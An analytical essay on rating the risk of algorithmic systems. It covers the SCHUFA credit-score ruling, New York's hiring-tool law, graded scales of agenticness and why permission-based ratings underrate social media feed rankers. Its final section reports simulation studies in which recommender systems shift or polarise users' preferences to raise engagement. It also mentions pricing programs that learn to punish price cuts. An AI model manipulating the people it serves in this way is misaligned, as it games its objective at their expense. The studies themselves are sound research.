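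On a formal reading of Chan and colleagues' definition, a bank employee who refuses the loan mediates the effect of the score. The CJEU looked instead at what the employee normally does with the score. This test is closer to the risk that applicants face, but it makes the status of a score depend on how its users behave. SCHUFA could send the same score to one bank that rejects every applicant with a low score and to another that regularly lends to them. Its scoring would clearly meet the CJEU's test in the first case, but might not in the second.

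The judgment sets no minimum share of cases. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores, so different evidence could lead to a different result. Refusal in "almost all" cases is clearly enough, but it is much less clear whether a tool that judges follow 70% of the time would qualify, especially if they would have made many of the same decisions without it.

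### New York's test for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer must have an independent auditor check such a tool for bias within the year before its use, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. But the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces discretionary decision-making. The city's rules define this as using the tool's score, classification or recommendation in one of three ways:

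- on its own, with no other factor considered
- as one of several criteria, with more weight than any of the others
- to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose an employer gives a program's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and experience 25%. The score has the most weight, so the law applies. If the employer instead gives the interview 40% and experience 20%, the score still has 40% but no longer outweighs every other criterion, so the tool can fall outside the law. A threshold based on relative weight can therefore miss a tool with a large influence.

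In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues examined the websites of 391 employers and found bias audits on 18 and notices to candidates on 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may have had no such software, and others may have decided that their recruiters kept enough discretion to put the tool outside the law's scope. Neither the researchers nor a job applicant could tell these cases apart from outside.

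The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases.

In the SCHUFA case, a court considered evidence about what lenders did with a score. Under Local Law 144, the employer first judges how much it relies on a tool, and if it concludes that the law does not cover the tool, it also has no duty to publish an audit. An indicator of directness would be more reliable if employers had to record how often the final choice differed from the tool's recommendation.

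### A simple estimate

Records of this kind would allow an assessor to estimate harm without deciding whether a system is "advisory". Let N be the number of cases a system handles, f the share in which people follow its advice, e the share of its advice that is wrong, and h the average harm when someone acts on an error. The expected harm is then

$$H = N \times f \times e \times h$$

In an invented example, a lending program advises on 100,000 applications a year. Staff follow its advice 95% of the time, 2% of the advice is wrong, and each error that takes effect costs someone $500. The expected harm is 100,000 × 0.95 × 0.02 × $500, or $950,000 a year. A second program has the same error rate and harm per error, but it makes decisions by itself, so all of them take effect. It handles only 10,000 applications a year, so its expected harm is $100,000. The advisory program is less direct, but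 its expected harm is more than nine times as high because it handles ten times as many applications and staff rarely reject its advice.

This calculation assumes that staff follow wrong advice as often as right advice. It also leaves out the harm they cause by rejecting advice that was right. Suppose they catch half of the lending program's 2,000 errors. They override it in 5,000 cases altogether, so the remaining 4,000 overrides replace good advice:

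| | Advice was wrong | Advice was right |
|---|---|---|
| Staff follow it | 1,000 errors | 94,000 correct decisions |
| Staff override it | 1,000 correct decisions | 4,000 errors |

If the only choices are to grant or refuse the loan, staff and program together make 5,000 errors, which cost $2.5 million. Without the staff, the program would make 2,000 errors, which cost $1 million. At this rate of overrides, even staff who caught all 2,000 of the program's errors would make more errors than the program alone, because they would still reject good advice in the other 3,000 cases.

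When a program chooses between two options and all errors are equally harmful, human review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides correct a mistake. That is impossible if staff override the program more than twice as often as it is wrong. An assessor who knows the override and error rates can therefore reject some claims that a human reviewer makes a system safer, without examining individual cases. If the rates don't rule a claim out, the assessor needs a sample of overrides and their outcomes. If a wrongly granted loan costs more than a wrongly refused one, the assessor also has to count the two kinds of error separately.

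## Graded agenticness for algorithmic systems

Chan and colleagues treat directness of impact as one part of *agenticness*, the degree to which a system acts as an agent. On this view, a program that grants loans by itself is more agentic than one that advises a lender. Other researchers have built similar graded scales. These scales combine measures of what a system can affect with measures of how it behaves, so two systems can both score highly and pose very different risks.

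### The trouble with yes or no

In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. Many philosophers require more, such as beliefs, desires and the ability to act for reasons, and by that standard a self-driving car may not qualify. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a Canadian symposium, describes this tension between the computing and philosophical uses of the word.

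Neither definition helps an inspector compare two machines in the same factory, because the first covers nearly all machines and the second covers none. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Dung objects on similar grounds to accounts of agency that have no degrees and either restrict it to humans or extend it to virtually every animal and AI system. Such accounts can't describe how two systems differ when both count as agents or neither does.

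Although agenticness can be graded, people compiling lists of agentic systems still tend to divide systems into agentic and non-agentic. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used Chan and colleagues' characteristics to choose the 67 agentic systems documented in *The AI Agent Index*. They left out systems without a meaningfully higher degree of agency than the chatbot ChatGPT-4o, and systems that could not do a diverse range of tasks, although breadth is not one of the characteristics. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, found the definition of agentic AI still unsettled. They excluded research on autonomous vehicles, drones and military equipment from their review because they consider the governance of physical devices a separate matter. Surveys of "agentic AI" therefore tend to omit specialised systems, including some that act on the world very directly.

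### Four characteristics that come in degrees

Chan and colleagues do not define agency. They list four characteristics and propose that a system has more agency the more of them it has, particularly in combination. One is directness of impact, and the others are:

- *Underspecification* is the degree to which the system can achieve a goal without anyone specifying how.
- *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
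- *Long-term planning* is the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, or to which it makes predictions far ahead.

A PID controller on a steam valve is direct, and it acts as if its objective were to close the gap between two temperatures. But an engineer has specified exactly how it responds to that gap, and it doesn't plan. Google and its AI company DeepMind have used reinforcement learning to control the cooling of data centres. In such a system, the designers supply an objective and the program learns which settings achieve it. Both programs control heating or cooling equipment, but the second is more agentic, mainly because it is more underspecified.

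Chan and colleagues use a literature review to illustrate an increase in agency. Someone with a search engine has to type the queries, choose and read the papers, follow up their bibliographies and write the text. With a more agentic system, the user names the topic and the program does the rest. Underspecification has risen because the user no longer needs to say which papers are relevant, and no longer has the chance to. Planning has risen too, since what the program finds in one paper can determine what it looks for next. Directness has risen only within the task, because the result is still a document that affects nothing until somebody reads it.

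The four characteristics have no scales or weights, which makes a system hard to rate when it has much of one and little of another. Chan and colleagues say that many factory robots are autonomous, in that they can run for a long time without a human operator, but do not have agency. Such robots work only within the factory and affect only the intended outcome, such as the product they are making.

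This verdict fits awkwardly with the rest of the scheme. Chan and colleagues say autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, so a robot that welds car doors all night should get at least some agency from that. It would be more consistent to say the robot has little agency, because someone has specified its movements and it plans nothing. The claim that it affects only the product is also true only while the robot works properly, because a malfunctioning arm can hit a person.

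### Does calling software an agent excuse its makers?

Some critics think the word "agent" draws attention away from the people who build and use a system. Daniel Leufer calls AI agency a myth that hides human agency, and Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue that designers control the behaviour of computational artefacts. If a company can say that its algorithm decided to raise prices, customers may have trouble finding anyone to hold responsible.

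Chan and colleagues reply that agency and responsibility are separate. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee chose what to do. Likewise, a developer can be responsible for a program whose actions nobody specified. They add that people who assume software can never have agency will not notice when they are handing their own decisions to it.

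The pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiments support this second point. The researchers wrote the learning rule, and the programs learned on their own to retaliate against price cuts. A retailer who thinks of such a program as a list of instructions has no reason to test it for conduct that isn't in the instructions.

The comparison with employment is less helpful for deciding who should pay for harm. A court can hold both an employee and an employer liable, but a program has no money or legal duties. People and companies must therefore bear all of the responsibility, and each may blame another. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposes that at least one person, company or other legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. It suggests that the division of responsibility should depend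 on the setting, so more may fall on the doctor when a hospital uses a diagnostic program, and more on the developer when the program is a consumer app. Because the principle covers only "direct" harm, it is unclear who would be accountable for harm caused when a landlord accepts a program's recommended rent.

Whether the word misleads people in practice is an empirical question. Chan and colleagues cite a survey about fictional AI robots in which respondents tended to hold the developers morally responsible rather than the robots. That is mildly reassuring, but people may answer differently when a real company tells them that its software made the decision.

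### Whose goal is it?

Goal-directedness is hard to score because Chan and colleagues define it by whether a system acts *as if* it had an objective, and an observer can describe almost anything that way. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C. One could say that its goal is to set the room to 20°C, or even that a rock has the goal of rolling down a hill. An observer needs a further principle to dismiss these goals as meaningless, and Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as arbitrary.

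They make the same argument about three other conditions for agency. An observer has to decide where the system ends, which events count as causes of its actions, and which changes in its behaviour count as adaptation. These choices, together with the test for meaningful goals, form a *reference frame*. A PID controller changes the valve opening as the temperature changes, so one observer may call it adaptive. Another may say it never adapts, because it always applies the same formula.

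*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a more definite test. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. Suppose a technician reverses some wiring, so that a thermostat's "on" signal cools the room instead of heating it. An ordinary thermostat keeps sending the signal as the room gets colder, so it fails the test. A program that learns from results might reverse its own rule and pass. But if an observer counts the thermostat and the technician as one system, the combination also passes, because the technician would eventually correct the wiring.

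Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their answer depends on the variables in the causal model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) identifies a more awkward dependence on whether the model includes "mechanism" variables, which describe how the ordinary variables behave. Adding them leaves the causal model essentially the same, but Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only when they are included.

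Abel and colleagues' argument is purely philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. Even if they are right, an assessor could still use a frame-dependent score by writing down the system's boundary, its objective and the changes that count as adaptation, so that a second assessor could repeat the rating. Speed is also relative, and police measure it against the road. Dung also denies that minimal goals exist only relative to an interpreter. Describing a chess program as trying to capture the queen helps a player predict its moves, while describing a pocket calculator as trying to get its sums right adds nothing. Dung thinks this difference reflects an objective pattern in how the two behave.

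This problem affects directness of impact less. Once the assessor has fixed the boundary, whether a valve opens without a person's approval does not depend on what goal anyone attributes to the controller.

### Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, provide the numbered levels that Chan and colleagues lack. They reviewed seven definitions of agents from computer science and drew out four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Goal complexity concerns how intricate the goals are that a system can pursue, and generality concerns how many kinds of task it can do. These three have the following levels, in which the *principal* is whoever directs the system:

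| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | Cannot perform a task in any domain |
| 1 | Does a single task; the principal directly oversees the rest | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One specific task |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal must be ready to take over | One goal that needs a more complex sequence of actions | A set of closely related tasks |
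| 3 | Does most tasks; the principal has a say in critical decisions | A complex goal split into subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances | Many subgoals that it must balance and put in order | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Sets its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

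The autonomy scale adapts the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars. A high level is not necessarily an achievement, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's capabilities are limited and reliably aligned and its effects are wholly contained.

The fourth dimension, *efficacy*, is a system's causal impact on its environment, weighted by how consequential that environment is. It depends on two judgements. The first is how much the system can change:

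- *Observation only*: it can't change anything.
- *Constrained*: it has few actions or weak ones, and the effects are typically local and temporary.
- *Intermediate*: it can make substantial and lasting changes.
- *Comprehensive*: it can reshape its environment and comes close to controlling it.

The second judgement is where the system acts. A *simulated* environment has fixed boundaries, and someone can often reset it. In a *mediated* environment, the system affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a *physical* environment, it acts on tangible objects without human mediation, and the results may be irreversible. The two judgements together give a level from E.0 to E.5:

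| Environment | Observation only | Constrained | Intermediate | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Apart from the observation-only column, the matrix follows a simple sum. If i is 1, 2 or 3 for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact, and v is 1, 2 or 3 for a simulated, mediated or physical environment, then

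$$E = i + v - 1$$

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a medical program that suggests diagnoses for a doctor to review with one that gives treatment through connected devices. If both have intermediate impact, the first is rated E.3 and the second E.4. Placing a person between the system and its effects always lowers the rating by exactly one level, whether that person examines the patient or approves every suggestion unread, even though studies of judges and doctors have found large differences between reviewers.

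The observation-only column also needs care. A program that only reads a factory's operating data is rated E.0, but an intruder who takes it over could use the data to plan an attack. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the matrix as initial guidance that might need more factors, such as speed and reversibility. They also suggest that *empowerment*, which measures how far a system's actions can influence what it later senses, could quantify impact.

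### A Go program, a taxi and a chatbot

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call a system's four levels its *agentic profile*. They give profiles for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, for the driverless cars of the company Waymo, and for ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot that could only produce text:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
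| Waymo | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves without supervision, but people start and end its games and deal with technical problems. It has lower efficacy than a Waymo car or ChatGPT-3.5 because it can affect only the outcome of a game. A Waymo car drives among other people and changes the traffic around it, with little or no chance of reversing its actions. ChatGPT-3.5 can translate, advise and write code, but it needs a person to start each task, and it affects the world only through the people who read its output.

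Generality and efficacy rank these three systems differently. ChatGPT-3.5 is the most general, and the car has by far the highest efficacy although it can only drive. A regulator who reviewed the systems in order of generality would reach the car second, even though it can run over a pedestrian. Three examples can't show how often the two rankings differ among real systems, but they show that neither dimension can replace the other.

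Efficacy can also rise while generality stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the language models ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same generality rating, G.3. They rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet one level higher for efficacy, at E.3, because its tools let it operate other software.

The goal-complexity scores are less convincing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a complex goal to a large maze with many choices at each junction. Go has more possible variations than there are atoms in the universe, yet they score AlphaGo below a chatbot that they say cannot break a sufficiently complex request into subtasks. The scale seems to give more weight to having many subgoals than to finding a way through a very large maze to one goal.

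### Scoring Knight Capital's order router

SMARS, the Knight Capital program that split "parent" orders for shares into smaller "child" orders, is a useful test for both schemes because it was narrow and simple but did a lot of damage.

Under Chan and colleagues' four characteristics, an assessor might score it like this:

| Characteristic | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low | It split orders by rules that programmers had written |
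| Directness of impact | High | Its orders reached exchanges without a person approving them |
| Goal-directedness | Medium | It worked towards filling each parent order |
| Long-term planning | Low | It looked no further than the order it was filling |

The third score depends on when the assessor observes the system. On the morning of the accident, the faulty server kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. Like the broken thermostat, it behaved as if its objective were whatever it happened to be doing. An assessor who judged the server by its designers' intention would say it failed to pursue its goal, while one who judged it by behaviour alone might infer a different goal.

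In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, SMARS rates G.1 for generality, since it did one job, and about GC.1 for goal complexity. It rates A.4 for autonomy if the assessor defines the work as routing orders, because it normally did that without help. If the assessor defines the work as running a brokerage, SMARS automated a single task and could rate as low as A.1.

Efficacy is harder to score because a stock exchange fits none of the matrix's rows. It isn't simulated, because nobody could simply reset it after Knight's trades. It wasn't mediated, because the exchanges' computers accepted the orders without human interpretation, and it isn't physical as defined, because shares are not tangible objects. An assessor who uses the mediated row and judges the impact constrained would score it E.2. An assessor who uses the physical row, because the orders took effect directly, and judges the impact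 intermediate would score it E.4.

The same gap affects Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own contrast between an adviser that recommends trades and a program that executes trades worth millions of dollars. A fourth row for digital systems that accept instructions without human approval would fix it. That row would include banks, exchanges and company databases, through which specialised software can do much of its harm.

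### Two other graded accounts

Shavit and colleagues define a system's agenticness as the degree to which it can adapt to reach complex goals in complex settings with little human supervision. Its four components are goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability to unexpected circumstances, and independent execution, which means achieving goals reliably with little human intervention.

For Shavit and colleagues, a system is more agentic if it can succeed in more complex environments, so a program that plays any board game expertly scores higher than one that plays only chess. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix instead rates the environment by how much depends on what happens in it. A controller for one valve in a nuclear plant would score low on the first measure and high on the second. Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness does not depend on having a physical form, and that many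 digital systems are more agentic than most robots. They add that the risks can increase when a system acts independently with physical consequences, as a driverless car does.

Dung grades agency on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, which is the ability to act for reasons. His levels of efficacy depend partly on the human's role. A system that only presents information to a person who then acts has no efficacy. One that acts under a person's supervision has low efficacy, and one that acts successfully on the physical world without assistance or monitoring has high efficacy. A program that acts only in a video game also has low efficacy, because its environment is virtual.

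On Dung's account, a system needs at least minimal goal-directedness to count as an agent. A robot that selects its movements entirely at random starts moving by itself and affects the world without help, but it isn't an agent because it has no goals. Conversely, Dung regards a person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, as an agent who lacks efficacy but scores highly on every other dimension. These are reasonable classifications for an account of agency, but a safety inspector would still need to treat the robot as a hazard, because it could break someone's arm.

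### Why the levels should not become one number

Adding up the levels in a profile hides which dimensions produced the total. For the examples above, with SMARS at A.4 and its efficacy set at E.3 as a compromise, the totals would be 14 for the Waymo car, 10 for ChatGPT-3.5, 9 for SMARS and 7 for AlphaGo. SMARS, a narrow program that could send binding orders worth billions of dollars, would rank just below a chatbot that could only write text, because its lower scores on generality and goal complexity outweigh its higher scores on autonomy and efficacy.

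Adding the levels is also doubtful because they only give an order, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not add them. Nothing shows that the step from E.1 to E.2 is as large as the step from E.4 to E.5, or that either is equivalent to one step of generality.

Dung has a stricter rule for calling one system more agentic than another. If a₁ to aₙ are the levels of system A, and b₁ to bₙ are those of system B, then A has more agency than B if

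$$a_k \ge b_k \text{ for every } k, \quad\text{and}\quad a_k > b_k \text{ for at least one } k$$

Under this rule, the Waymo car in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles is more agentic than AlphaGo because it is higher on all four dimensions. The rule doesn't rank the car against ChatGPT-3.5, since the chatbot is more general, and it doesn't rank SMARS against the chatbot either. It therefore leaves some systems unranked, but it avoids an arbitrary weighting of a program's breadth against its power to act.

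The separate levels are more useful to an assessor because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link each dimension to a different decision. Autonomy affects how closely people should monitor a system. Periodic review may be enough at A.1, while a system at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and an override. Efficacy indicates how strong the safety measures should be. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the system is doing what its users want, and generality helps determine whether rules for a single sector are enough. By these criteria, SMARS would have needed constant monitoring, a way to stop it and firm limits on its orders, but only fairly simple tests of whether it filled orders correctly.

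### Which dimensions measure access?

We can separate access from behaviour by imagining an unchanged program in a new setting, because the scores that change depend on access. If SMARS sent its orders to a practice exchange with pretend money, it would split them in the same way, so its goal complexity and generality would not change. Its efficacy would fall because the environment would be simulated.

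| Dimension | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|
| Directness of impact (Chan and colleagues) | Access |
| Efficacy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel; Dung) | Access, and partly how well the system can use it |
| Autonomy (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel); independent execution (Shavit and colleagues) | Both: how much supervision people provide, and how much the system needs |
| Autonomy (Dung) | Behaviour: whether the system starts acting by itself and learns |
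| Underspecification, goal-directedness, goal complexity, planning, adaptability, intentionality | Behaviour |
| Generality; environmental complexity | Behaviour: the range of tasks or settings in which the system succeeds |

Most of the dimensions measure behaviour, so an overall impression of how agentic a system is will depend mostly on its behaviour. This emphasis may suit research on general-purpose agents, which can use their abilities to gain further access. For a specialised system whose connections are fixed, the few access dimensions better indicate the greatest harm it could do, while the behavioural ones help an assessor judge how predictable it will be.

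None of the four schemes has a separate dimension for the number of people affected. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognise that efficacy rises sharply when a company builds an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users, and they suggest scale as a possible addition to the matrix. In the current matrix, a text-only chatbot with constrained impact is at E.2 whether it has ten users or a hundred million.

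## Why permission-based ratings score recommender systems too low

Permission-based ratings score a system by the actions it is authorised and equipped to carry out itself, and leave out the number of users. This omission matters most for recommender systems. The program that ranks posts in a social media feed may serve hundreds of millions of people, but it scores near the bottom of the scale because it doesn't move anything, spend money or command other machines.

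### How a feed ranker works

In 2023, Twitter described the program behind its "For You" feed. Users were posting about 500 million tweets a day, and the program had to pick a handful for each person. Each time it built a feed, it went through four stages:

1. *Candidate selection.* It collected about 1,500 tweets from a pool of hundreds of millions. On average, half came from accounts the user followed. It found the rest by looking at what similar users had responded to, and by comparing numerical profiles of users' interests with those of tweets.
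2. *Prediction.* A neural network estimated the probability of ten responses to each candidate, such as a like or a reply. A video service might predict viewing time instead.
3. *Ordering.* The program turned the probabilities into a score for each tweet and sorted the tweets by score.
4. *Filtering.* Further rules made the feed more balanced and varied, and the program then mixed in adverts.

The score is a weighted sum. If P_k(u, x) is the predicted probability that user u gives response k to post x, and w_k is the weight the company has chosen for that response, then

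$$\text{score}(u,x) = \sum_{k} w_k\,P_k(u,x)$$

Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a click on "not interested" −50. The ranker compares a holiday photo with an angry claim about a politician:

| | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.15 |
| Angry claim | 5% | 5% | 0.4% | 0.35 |

The claim ranks higher, although fewer people would like it and more would reject it. If an engineer cuts the weight of a reply from 10 to 2, the photo scores 0.07 and the claim −0.05, so the order reverses. That one change could alter every user's feed without giving the program any new permission.

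The ranker also learns from its own results. Twitter trained the neural network continuously on users' responses, and in 2020 it had already described a system for collecting training data for its home feed in real time. The posts the ranker shows people therefore affect its later predictions. If it never shows someone a post about gardening, it gets no clicks to indicate that they like gardening.

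Twitter, now called X, has changed its ranker, but the basic sequence is similar. ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post* explains that the program begins by fetching the user's recent likes, replies and reposts. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, then ranks posts from followed accounts together with posts from elsewhere, according to X's 2026 description of its code.

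### The feed beside a robot vacuum

An assessor could list a feed ranker's permissions in the same way as those of the program that reordered stock for hardware shops:

| Permission | Feed ranker |
|---|---|
| Read | Posts, lists of followed accounts, records of past responses |
| Write | The order of posts in each user's feed |
| Spend | Nothing |
| Trigger | Nothing beyond displaying the feed |

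Tracing the chain of programs showed that the stock program could in effect spend the company's money. This method reveals little about a recommender system, because its output goes through a screen to a person, who doesn't appear on a list of programs.

A robot vacuum has motors and can bump into things, so the three permission-based methods all rate it as the greater concern:

| Method | Robot vacuum | Feed ranker |
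|---|---|---|
| List of permissions | Drives around a home and runs a brush | Orders posts on a screen |
| Efficacy matrix | E.3 (constrained, physical) | E.2 (constrained, mediated) |
| Military software criticality index | 3 | 5 |

In the efficacy matrix, the vacuum gains a level because it touches physical objects, while the feed affects the outside world only through its readers. In the military index, a lower number means more checking is required. The vacuum scores 3 if its software controls potentially hazardous hardware and the worst accident is a minor injury, such as painfully tangled hair. The feed's ranker neither controls such hardware nor supplies safety information, so it falls into the lowest control category, which requires no safety work. This is reasonable for a standard about accidents with military equipment, but a regulator who applied its categories to social media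 would never examine a feed.

The E.2 rating is open to dispute. A ranker has only one kind of action, but that action can have a large effect, so an assessor could call its impact intermediate instead of constrained. That would raise the ranker's rating to E.3, which is still no higher than the vacuum's.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their matrix's ratings heuristics and say that a precise assessment requires analysing the sector in which the system operates. They suggest adding scale and speed to the matrix, and they allow for changes to the relative weight of mediated and physical environments. They are therefore not committed to the view that a vacuum is more dangerous than a feed.

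Williams and Yampolskiy's accident-risk table puts the two systems in the opposite order. The vacuum's movement is a medium risk there, while a feed ranker would presumably share the catastrophic rating of the chatbot Tay, which posted on the same kind of network. The table's ratings reflect how effects spread after an output, which a list of permissions leaves out.

### What the low rating misses

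The most obvious omission is the number of people a system reaches. Adding it would raise the vacuum's rating too, since a popular model may be in millions of homes. But when one vacuum gets stuck, the others are usually unaffected, whereas a new weight in a recommender's ranking formula can affect every user at once. An assessor should therefore ask how many people a single change or fault can reach, as well as how many use the product.

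Permission-based ratings also count the person who reads the feed as a safeguard. Twitter's program ran about 5 billion times a day, so nobody could have reviewed each ranking before it appeared. A judge who receives a recommendation also gets the case file, but a user who scrolls through 30 posts has no way of knowing what was in the other 1,470 candidates. They can ignore a post they dislike, but they can't object when one is left out.

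Small effects disappear as well, because the assessor rates one typical output at a time. Suppose a platform with 100 million users changes its ranking so that posts about a fad diet appear slightly higher. Before the change, 5% of users would have tried the diet within a year, and afterwards 5.1% do. If N is the number of users and Δp the change in probability, the number of extra people on the diet is

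$$N \times \Delta p = 100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 100{,}000$$

If the diet makes one in a hundred of the 100,000 additional people who try it ill, the change causes 1,000 illnesses. Yet any one user's chance of trying the diet has risen by only one in a thousand, which an assessor might reasonably call negligible. The 100,000 is a net figure, so the change could have led 300,000 people to start the diet and put off 200,000 others.

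A simple experiment would need about 750,000 users in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small at the usual 5% significance level. A large platform can run an experiment of that size, but a university panel of 10,000 volunteers is far too small.

Slow effects are also easy to miss, because a permission list describes what a system can do at one moment, while some harms build up over months of ordinary use. Chan and colleagues warn that even systems making low-stakes decisions can cause delayed harm, because actions that seem trivial individually can together do lasting damage. Retraining can also prolong an effect after its original cause has gone. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The recommender learned from users' behaviour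 during the campaign, and the platform remained more engaging after it ended, which a review of the campaign's immediate results would not have shown.

### Changing users instead of predicting them

A ranker's influence on people may be part of how it improves, rather than just a side effect. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a program can get better at predicting clicks either by learning more about its users or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. For example, a news ranker could learn a reader's varied tastes, or it could show so much football that the reader loses interest in everything else.

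Krueger and colleagues tested this on a simulated news site. Seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click, without any reward for later clicks. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains 20 copies of the network in parallel and regularly replaces the least accurate with duplicates of the most accurate.

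This made the predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift further and faster. The likely reason is that selection favours copies whose recommendations happen to make their users more predictable. Those copies score better later, so they are more likely to be kept, even though each copy is trained only on the next click. A company that tests several rankers for a month and keeps the one with the most engagement may select for influence in a similar way. An assessor who checks only whether the ranker plans ahead would miss this selection effect.

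Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift in users' interests into the simulation. Their experiment shows that a training method can increase such drift, but not that this happens on real news sites. Population-based training increased the drift only among networks that were more than 60% accurate, so weaker predictors may be unable to exploit it. The researchers also tried moving the copies between separate groups of users, so that none would benefit from its own influence. This worked in two simpler tests but not on the simulated news site.

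Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a program that did have an incentive to look ahead. They define user tampering as influencing a user's opinions to get more engagement later. Under their test, a program is exploiting user tampering if it would have learned to recommend something different, in at least one situation, in a world where recommendations had no effect on anyone's preferences.

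Their program used Q-learning, as the colluding pricing programs did. It made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users differed in how likely they were to click on each source. A "strong left" user, for instance, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%.

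With left-wing users, the program typically went through three phases:

| Part of the session | Main recommendations | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | Left-wing and centrist | Reveals the user's leaning |
| Second quarter | Right-wing | Makes the user more left-wing |
| Second half | Left-wing | Collects the extra clicks |

It did the reverse with right-wing users. It recommended centrist articles to the centrist, whose opinions it could not shift. Polarising people can produce more clicks. If the strong left user had a constant 40% chance of clicking on each left-wing article, 30 of them would produce an expected 12 clicks. Suppose the program instead shows eight left-wing articles, then seven right-wing ones that raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles to the 75% limit, then 15 more left-wing ones. The expected total is 3.2 + 0.7 + 11.25, or about 15 clicks.

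However, a much cruder program earned similar rewards. It recommended sources at random for the first third of the session and then kept recommending whichever had done best. This suggests that a platform could avoid deliberate tampering without losing much engagement, at least in this simulation. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it more worrying that Q-learning kept learning the tampering strategy even though a safer one was almost as good. They acknowledge that their model is highly simplified. They based the polarising effect on research with real social media users but chose its form themselves.

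*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a ranker that maximised immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a whole series of recommendations. In the simulation, some tastes made users more predictable and therefore easier to satisfy.

The researchers scored the items users chose in three ways. They used the tastes each user had developed with that ranker, the tastes the user started with, and the "natural" tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations:

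| Ranker | Developed tastes | Initial tastes | Natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column shows ordinary engagement, the figure a company would normally look at, and the long-term ranker scores much higher on it than the short-term ranker. But the long-term ranker's users ended up choosing items they would not have valued at the start. The short-term ranker also shifted tastes, though less, so limiting how far ahead a ranker optimises reduces the problem but does not remove it.

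The penalty largely corrected the shift. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30% compared with the unpenalised long-term ranker, which a company that sells advertising would probably consider large. Compared with the short-term ranker, the loss is only about 8%. All three rankers do nothing except choose what to show, so a permission-based rating would give them the same score.

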